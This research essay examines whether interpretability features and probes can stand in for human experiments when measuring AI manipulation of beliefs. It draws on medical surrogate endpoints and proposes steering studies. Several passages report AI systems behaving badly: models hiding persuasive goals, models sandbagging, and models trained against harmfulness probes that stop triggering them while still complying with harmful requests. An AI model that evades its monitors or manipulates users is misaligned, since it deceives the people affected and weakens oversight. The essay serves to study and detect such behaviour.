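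Correcting for many tests does not solve every problem of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

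Correcting for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations, but a probe on a random network can pass a strict test because even that network gives different words different activations. The probe can therefore learn to separate "wonderful" from "terrible". Similarly, it might predict belief change because it can tell conversations about savings from conversations about vaccination.

The remedy is to rerun the whole analysis on a randomised network and see how much better the trained one does. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied similar controls to SAEs by leaving some of their main components random. These SAEs still did well at finding features that matched known concepts, and in tests of editing what a model reported about a subject. A persuasion feature from a trained model should predict changes in people clearly better than features from such a control.

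### Opposite effects in different people

If a guilt appeal raises ratings by 6 points for half of people and lowers them by 6 for the rest, a feature that detects guilt appeals perfectly will have no overall correlation with signed belief change.

One way to look for such differences is to compare the spread of belief changes in the treated and control groups. A study of psychotherapy, *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms*, estimates the spread of individual effects as

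√(SD of change in treated group² − SD of change in control group²)

Comparing the spread of rating changes between groups can show whether an effect varies from person to person, if the effects are unrelated to how people would have changed anyway. But with ratings as variable as those in PUPPET, it is a weak test. If changes in the control group have a standard deviation of 22 points, effects of +6 for half the people and −6 for the rest would raise it only to 22.8. Detecting that difference would take about 6,100 people per group. The similar spreads in PUPPET with and without a hidden goal are therefore poor evidence that everyone reacted alike.

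A larger spread wouldn't prove that effects differ either. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* lists other causes, including selective dropout and properties of the measurement, and recommends treating a difference in spread only as a reason for further analysis.

It is better to predict which trait will make people react differently, measure it before the conversation, and test whether the feature's effect depends on it. If guilt raises ratings by 6 points among people who trust AI and lowers them by 6 among people who don't, a trial with about 420 people, half in each group, would have 80 per cent power to detect the 12-point difference between the two effects.

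Smaller differences are much harder to detect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post on statistical modelling, explains why. An estimate of the difference between two groups' effects has twice the standard error of an estimate of the average effect. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, the standard error is four times as large relative to the difference, so researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people to detect it. A trial that needs 950 people to detect an average effect of 4 points would need about 15,200 to detect a 2-point difference between groups.

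Differences between groups can also depend on which outcome is measured. Akbulut and colleagues found that, on health and public policy, participants in India were more likely than those in Britain and America to act as the model encouraged, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs.

### When there is too little variation to predict

Researchers can't learn much about a feature that is almost always at the same level, which could easily happen with a model that rarely tries to manipulate anyone. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it also affects research on hiring. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* explains that performance ratings exist only for people who got the job, whose test scores are likely to vary less than those of all applicants. If the standard deviation of their scores is half that of all applicants, the standard correction roughly doubles the correlation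 between scores and ratings.

Restricting the range of conversations weakens a manipulation feature's measured correlation with influence in two ways. Halving the spread of real differences between conversations would reduce the true correlation from 0.20 to about 0.10. It would also make the feature reading less reliable, because the measurement error stays the same. In the example with a real variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, the real variance falls to 1 and the reliability to 0.5. With an outcome reliability of 0.6, the expected correlation is 0.056, and researchers would need about 2,500 people to detect it instead of 400.

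If a feature varies little across the conversations studied, researchers can miss its relationship with influence. They can avoid this by using prompts or steering to create conversations with low, medium and high readings. But the correlation will then be larger than in ordinary use, where the feature varies less, so they should also report how many points of belief change accompany a given increase in the feature.

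The outcome has to vary as well. If a conversation moved every participant by exactly 10 points, a trial would easily detect the effect, but there would be no differences between participants for a feature to predict. Krajcsi makes the general point that in psychological tasks, small differences between people make an average effect easier to detect but individual scores less reliable. Researchers therefore need both a strongly persuasive model and conversations that persuade by different amounts.

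### Telling manipulation from honest persuasion

Even if a feature labelled "emotional pressure" passes all these checks and predicts belief change in new people on new topics, it may still track clear evidence or fluent prose. Emotional passages are often vivid and well organised, and they may change beliefs because they are easier to follow. At least three kinds of test can help separate these possibilities.

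One comparison keeps the factual content fixed. Researchers write pairs of messages with the same facts in the same order at about the same length, one with a high feature reading and one with a low one. Raters check that both are equally clear. If the plain version moves people by 6 points and the version with an appeal to guilt moves them by 9, the extra 3 points can't come from additional facts.

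This is good evidence that the feature doesn't merely track evidence, but it isn't proof of manipulation. The same facts can influence people differently depending on their wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is being manipulative. Some cues also can't be separated from the factual content. A false deadline is itself a factual claim, so the matched version would need a true sentence in its place.

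The second test looks at the accuracy of people's final beliefs. Researchers choose statements with known answers and randomly assign the model to argue for true or false ones. Good evidence should help the true side more, while a technique that works whatever the facts are should help both sides about equally. In this invented example, the figures are movements towards the model's side:

| Messages with a high reading for | Model argues for a true claim | Model argues for a false claim |
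|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 12 points | 4 points |
| Feature B | 7 points | 7 points |

Feature A behaves more like evidence and feature B more like pressure, even though A is associated with more persuasion when the claim is true. The test requires both true and false claims, because if the model argued only for true ones, both features would be associated with more accurate beliefs, even if either worked through scare stories.

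The two main limitations are that many important questions, such as whether to support universal basic income, have no agreed answer, and that a model that invents convincing evidence can be as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones. Feature B might therefore represent fabricated evidence rather than emotional pressure. Both would usually count as manipulation, but they would need different labels.

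The third test is whether people still endorse the change once they know how it came about. After the second rating, researchers explain the model's goal and the techniques it used, then ask for another rating. If Maria's rating had risen from 40 to 65 because of correct figures about inflation, she would probably keep most of the increase after learning that the operator wanted to promote the fund. If a false deadline had caused the increase, she would have good reason to go back towards 40. The debriefing in PUPPET would have been a good time to ask for this extra rating.

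Disclosing a model's hidden goal also influences people. They may reject sound arguments because they resent the goal, or defend a bad decision because they don't want to feel foolish. A comparison group can help with the first problem. Researchers could give this group an honest argument from a model with the same hidden goal, disclose the goal, and measure how much of the change people withdraw. If people withdraw 5 points after an honest argument and 15 after a manipulative one, the 10-point gap is more informative than either figure alone.

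### The objection that nobody agrees on how to measure bypassed reasoning

Critics could object that these tests measure several different things, none of which is manipulation. If manipulation means bypassing or undermining someone's reasoning, researchers have no agreed way to measure whether that has happened. The definition is also in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a literal reading of "bypassing" would exclude guilt trips, since the target usually notices and thinks about them. A looser reading, which covers any non-rational influence, would include dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

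One reply is to drop the idea of bypassing and look at how the influence harms a person's reasoning. Hanna, a philosopher discussed in the encyclopedia, suggests that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that make deliberation worse. Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Renzo holds that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason, intending to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. These accounts handle guilt trips better, and Gorin's fits the comparison of true and false claims quite closely. But they leave open which reasons count when, for instance, a message serves someone's financial interests but conflicts with her moral values.

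Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which gives people false beliefs or unwarranted emotions. This leaves out nagging, which involves no obvious trick. Others say that pressure short of coercion can be manipulative, but that does not cover a calm lie, since it exerts no obvious pressure. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but argues that it fails too.

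Researchers don't have to settle this debate before running an experiment, because each account suggests something they could measure.

| Account of manipulation | Possible measure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | How much of the change people withdraw after disclosure | An obvious guilt trip |
| Failure to track reasons | Whether messages work equally well for true and false claims | Selective facts that work better for true claims |
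| Trickery | False beliefs, or fear out of proportion to the risk | Nagging |
| Pressure | Whether people felt that refusing would cost them something | A calm lie |

If a feature predicts the relevant harm on several of these measures, the case for calling it a manipulation feature is fairly strong, whichever account is right. If it predicts harm on only one, a narrower label would be more accurate, such as "predicts belief changes that people withdraw after disclosure". Researchers can test that narrower claim without first agreeing on a theory of manipulation.

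The objection is therefore a stronger argument against using a single manipulation score than against testing features. It is also less serious for specific features. An experiment can determine whether a message contains a false deadline and whether people would have made the same choice without it, even if philosophers never agree on what manipulation is.

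## When could a feature stand in for an experiment with people?

A feature could stand in for an experiment with people only if earlier experiments had shown that when a model's feature readings change, its influence on people reliably changes too. Medical researchers have long used substitute measurements, called surrogates, in place of the outcomes that matter, usually because surrogates are cheaper or available sooner. A trial of a heart drug might record blood pressure for a few months instead of counting deaths for ten years. Similarly, a developer testing a new version of a chatbot might prefer reading a feature to recruiting thousands of participants.

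### Drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to hope that the drugs would save lives. To test this, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had recruited 2,309 patients by March 1989. One of three drugs had suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers randomly assigned those patients to an active drug or a placebo.

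The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months per patient. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, 56 died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0 per cent). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Irregular heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, so anyone who judged the drugs by their effect on heartbeats would have recommended them, even though more of the patients taking them died.

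*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022), a review of surrogates in drug approval, describes three ways a surrogate can fail to predict the outcome, all of which could apply to a feature. The surrogate may be correlated with the outcome without causing it, as when a "guilt" feature is active in replies that persuade people for other reasons. It may lie on only one of several causal paths, so a model that uses guilt less could still mislead people by leaving out facts. Or the treatment may also affect the outcome in ways the surrogate doesn't capture, as when a new round of training lowers the feature's activation but also makes the model more fluent and more convincing.

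### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A measurement qualifies if testing whether the treatment affects it also validly tests whether the treatment affects the true outcome. He gave criteria for checking this in trials that record the time until an event such as death. In the simplified version below, Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. For a chatbot, Z is the model version, S is the feature reading for a conversation, and T is the person's later belief.

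| Criterion | In symbols | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome | P(T given S and Z) = P(T given S) | At the same feature reading, people end up with the same beliefs whichever version they used |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | P(T given S) ≠ P(T) | Beliefs differ between conversations with high and low readings |
| The treatment's effect on the surrogate changes the average outcome | The average of E(T given S) differs between treatments | The versions' readings differ in a way that changes average belief |

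The third criterion excludes changes that cancel out. For example, a new version might raise the reading in half of its conversations and lower it in the other half, which would leave average belief unchanged.

The first criterion is the hardest to meet, and the heart drugs must have failed it. If they had affected survival only by suppressing irregular beats, they should have reduced deaths. A feature would fail it whenever two versions differed in some other persuasive quality. Suppose version B moves people 6 points more than version A, but only 4 points more when researchers compare conversations with equal readings. The feature then accounts for a third of the difference, and something else in the text accounts for the rest. (Even this comparison needs care, because the people who end up with equal readings under two versions may differ in openness.)

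Researchers often apply a looser test. According to *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, this test requires the treatment's effect on the outcome to become statistically insignificant after adjusting for the surrogate. A feature can pass too easily in a small study. If the remaining gap were 4 points with a margin of error of 5, the feature would pass even though it didn't account for most of the effect.

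Molenberghs (2002) also points out that the criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for yes-or-no measurements, so they might suit a decision about whether to donate better than a belief rating from 0 to 100.

Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might work when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. A feature that works when comparing steering strengths might fail when comparing models with different training data. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his standard, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard probably unrealistic. Later statisticians have mostly tried to measure how good a surrogate is instead of asking whether it is perfect.

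### Predicting which person changes and which version changes people more

Weir and Taylor distinguish two levels at which a surrogate can work. At the individual level, it predicts which patients will do well. At the trial level, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. A feature that works at the individual level would predict which conversations have more belief change, and one that works at the trial level would predict which model version changes people's beliefs more.

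In this invented example, researchers randomly assign people to six versions of a model. They then split each version's conversations into two groups, one with readings above that version's average and one with readings below it.

| Version | Average feature reading | Belief change, lower readings | Belief change, higher readings | Average belief change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
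| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Within each of the six versions of the model, people whose conversations had higher feature readings changed their beliefs by 4 points more. But across the versions, the correlation between average reading and average belief change is −0.26. A developer who chose version 1 for its low reading would release the second most influential version. This could happen if the feature tracked how engaged each person was, while the versions differed mainly in how many facts they gave.

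The matching design, which relates activations to belief change across conversations, provides evidence at the individual level. Evidence at the trial level requires many randomised comparisons, because each version contributes only one point to the correlation. With six versions, a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.99.

According to Weir and Taylor, Germany's health technology agency treats a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85. If the observed correlation were 0.95, a developer would need about 15 model versions to meet this standard. At 0.9, it would need about 85. These figures assume that researchers know each version's effect exactly, so the real numbers would be higher.

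Drug regulators have often accepted surrogates on much weaker evidence. Weir and Taylor cite a review of American cancer-drug approvals based on surrogates, which found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival for 61 per cent of them. They also cite a comparison of 185 trials, in which those using surrogates found effects 28 to 48 per cent larger than those using outcomes that matter to patients. If features behaved similarly, a developer who relied on one would tend to overestimate how much a safety measure had helped.

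### A study that could test a manipulation feature

Take a feature labelled "false urgency". One study could test whether it works as a surrogate for at least one kind of change to a model:

1. Researchers use labelled text to choose the feature, the layer, the pooling method and the steering vector, and publish their analysis plan before recruiting anyone.
2. They randomly assign each participant one of four topics, a side for the model to argue, and one of eight groups. Five groups use steering strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. One uses random directions, one uses a vector for humour, and one has an unrelated conversation with the unsteered model.
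3. Participants rate their belief before and after, outside the chat, and make a low-stakes choice. The main outcome is signed belief change.
4. Researchers replay every conversation through an unsteered copy of the model and record the activations.
5. They repeat the study with a second model from a different family.

Replaying the text through an unsteered copy of the model is essential because steering changes the feature's reading directly. Readings from the steered model would rise with steering strength even if the text stayed the same. Readings from the unsteered copy show how strongly the text itself activates the feature.

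The researchers may also need different directions for reading and steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared these directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three open models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer than the best probes to the plain difference between average activations. A small example shows how a probe can differ from the plain difference. Suppose the average activations for manipulative and harmless text differ by (2, 1), and that within each kind of text the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The best probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 4). The probe therefore relies mainly on the second number, which is less noisy, while the plain difference points mostly along the first.

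They also had a good way to keep random controls from being too weak. They matched directions by how much each one changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. A manipulation vector that had a larger effect than these controls would have done more than disturb the writing.

If belief changes have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in PUPPET, detecting a 4-point difference between two groups takes about 475 people in each. Eight groups would need 3,800 people, and repeating the experiment with a second model would bring the total to 7,600. This is expensive but feasible, since Kirk and colleagues recruited over 3,500 people for their trials of warmth.

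The clearest result against the feature would be if steering changed the text but not people's beliefs. Suppose steering at a strength of 1 raised the readings on replay and human raters found many more false deadlines, but people's beliefs moved only 0.5 points more than in the random-direction group. The margin of error would be about 2.8 points, so the study would rule out an extra effect larger than about 3.3 points. The feature's label could still be right, but the feature would fail as a surrogate for influence. It would also fail if the steering groups differed by several points at equal readings, or if the effect reversed in the second model.

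A successful result would also justify only limited use of the feature. Testing four topics at four nonzero steering strengths in two models would give 32 comparisons with an unsteered group, but each would have only about 120 people per group and a standard error of nearly 3 points. In all 32, researchers would also change the model in the same way, by steering it. Developers could reasonably use the feature to compare steering strengths, but they would need further trials before using it to compare newly trained models.

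### Other models, subjects and populations

Each model has its own activations, so researchers must convert a direction from one model before using it in another. Sadeghi and Becker ran the same neutral text through two models and fitted a linear map between their activations. Probes transferred with this map kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance accuracy of the second model's own probes. If the second model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.90, the transferred one would score between about 0.82 and 0.86.

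Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 pairings, but only three pairings met the researchers' preset criteria for a clear verdict. A developer might therefore be able to reuse a probe as a monitor in a new model, but not the matching steering vector.

Results for deception probes are less encouraging about transfer between subjects. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. A generic probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, but only 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure, where it would usually rank an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie. Probes matched to the type of deception averaged 0.797, although the researchers chose the best match for each dataset after seeing the results. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*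 (2026), a probe trained on role play scored 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset but 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

Differences in text length can also make a probe appear to transfer better than it does. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe transferred across languages and model families. Transfer across languages held up when the researchers matched the texts for length, but transfer across model families was more fragile.

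Manipulation is probably at least as varied as deception, so a developer may need separate probes for guilt trips, false deadlines and selective facts. Even a probe that detects manipulation perfectly in a new setting may not predict its influence on people there, since the Google DeepMind results varied by subject and country. Each new population therefore needs at least a small study with people.

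### Training a model against its own features

Once developers use a feature as a target, the model may learn to change the feature without changing the behaviour. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable when people use it as a target.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a mild form of this pressure. Their probe read the activations of a reward model, a second model that scores a chatbot's replies, and they subtracted the probe's output from the score:

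new score = original score − weight × sycophancy reading

They then had a chatbot write up to 32 pieces of feedback on each of 300 poems and kept the highest-scoring one. With the original score, considering more candidates made the feedback depend more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem. Adding the penalty made it depend less on the user's opinion. GPT-4 judged how positive the feedback was, so the experiment measured the chatbot's behaviour, not its effect on poets.

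Choosing the lowest reading can make an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose half of the variation in a feature's readings is error, and a developer always picks the lowest of 32 readings. That reading will be about 2.1 standard deviations below average, but only about 1 standard deviation of that difference will be real improvement.

Training the model itself applies more pressure. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to lower the readings of probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. When the harmfulness probes were fixed, the models stopped triggering them but still complied with harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed, harmful compliance fell. The same method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New probes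 still detected dishonesty afterwards, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

Some of the improvements were odd. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". Training with updated harmfulness probes also produced a lot of garbled text, though training for honesty did not.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also found that probes can still detect toxicity after a model is trained against one. They trained a small model to prefer responses that a toxicity probe rated as less toxic. The share of toxic responses fell from 23 to 14 per cent, and new probes detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.926. After similar training with a text classifier instead, the share fell to 11 per cent, but new probes reached only 0.770. They ran each experiment once, so the difference could be partly chance.

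These results suggest that a feature can still work as a monitor after a model is trained on it. But detecting a behaviour is easier than predicting its effect on people. In Prentice's terms, the training is a new treatment, so an earlier link between the feature and belief change may no longer hold. A model penalised for guilt appeals might start leaving out an investment's fees instead. Updating the probe wouldn't reveal the omission if the labelled examples contained only guilt appeals. Developers who train against a feature should therefore run a new trial with people afterwards.

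### Simulated users

Developers could also use language models to simulate users instead of testing on people. This is inexpensive and exposes nobody to manipulation, but it works only if the simulated users change their minds in response to the same things as people do.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

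The models misjudged 41.1 to 46.1 per cent of the replies, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing. Their agreement with the authors (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.079 and 0.178. GPT-5.5 did best. The models agreed with one another more than with people, so averaging several models' answers wouldn't remove the errors they share.

The models' judgments also depended heavily on the instructions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the author, it wrongly accepted an unpersuasive reply in 37.6 per cent of its judgments and wrongly rejected a persuasive one in 8.0 per cent. When it predicted the author's reaction as an outside observer, wrong acceptances fell to 8.6 per cent and wrong rejections rose to 38.2 per cent. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers.

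Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 41.7 per cent of the human authors but only 24.3 per cent of the simulated ones on average. If this difference holds more widely, a model that relied on emotional pressure would look safer with simulated users than it was. But there were only about 60 such replies, so the human figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The comparison may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. They had no information about the authors beyond the post, and Chen and colleagues did not test how well other people could predict the same reactions. Some authors may also have changed their minds later in the discussion, after a reply that was counted as a failure. Language models' forecasts of belief change in *The Hidden Puppet Master* looked better, although regression to the mean could explain much of that success.

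Simulated users are still useful for checking the steering software, finding the steering strengths at which the text becomes incoherent, and deciding which versions to test on people. A developer who wanted to use them to rank versions by how much they influence people would have to validate them like any other surrogate, by comparing their rankings with those from many human trials.

### How much proof each use needs

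Weir and Taylor rank evidence for surrogates in three levels. The lowest is biological plausibility, the next is an association between the surrogate and the outcome, and the highest is randomised trials in which treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. A feature doesn't need evidence at the highest level for every use.

The least demanding use of a feature is finding conversations for human review. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are manipulative, and a probe flags 80 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 800 manipulative conversations and 9,990 others. Only about 7 per cent of the flagged conversations will be manipulative, but that is about 74 times the share in a random sample. For this purpose, the developer needs an accurate label and tests on realistic conversations, but does not need to measure people's beliefs.

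Replaying comparable conversations through one fixed reader model can support the claim that version B of a model has a lower reading on the guilt feature than version A. To claim that version B influences people less, a developer also needs randomised trials showing that differences in the feature go with differences in influence across versions of the same kind. Until it has those trials, the developer should test the new version on people directly, at least when the decision is important.

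A feature reading may help show that a model used a manipulative technique, but it can't establish that users were harmed. Showing that people made worse decisions because of the technique requires separate evidence, as it does under the EU's ban.

Claims about a particular person are even harder to support. Suppose 50 per cent of people buy a bad investment after talking to a manipulative version of a model, compared with 40 per cent after talking to an ordinary one. If researchers assigned the versions at random and chance doesn't explain the gap, at least a fifth of the buyers in the first group bought because of the manipulation. The trial can't show which buyers those were. A high feature reading in one buyer's conversation wouldn't show that manipulation caused the purchase either, because that buyer might have bought anyway.
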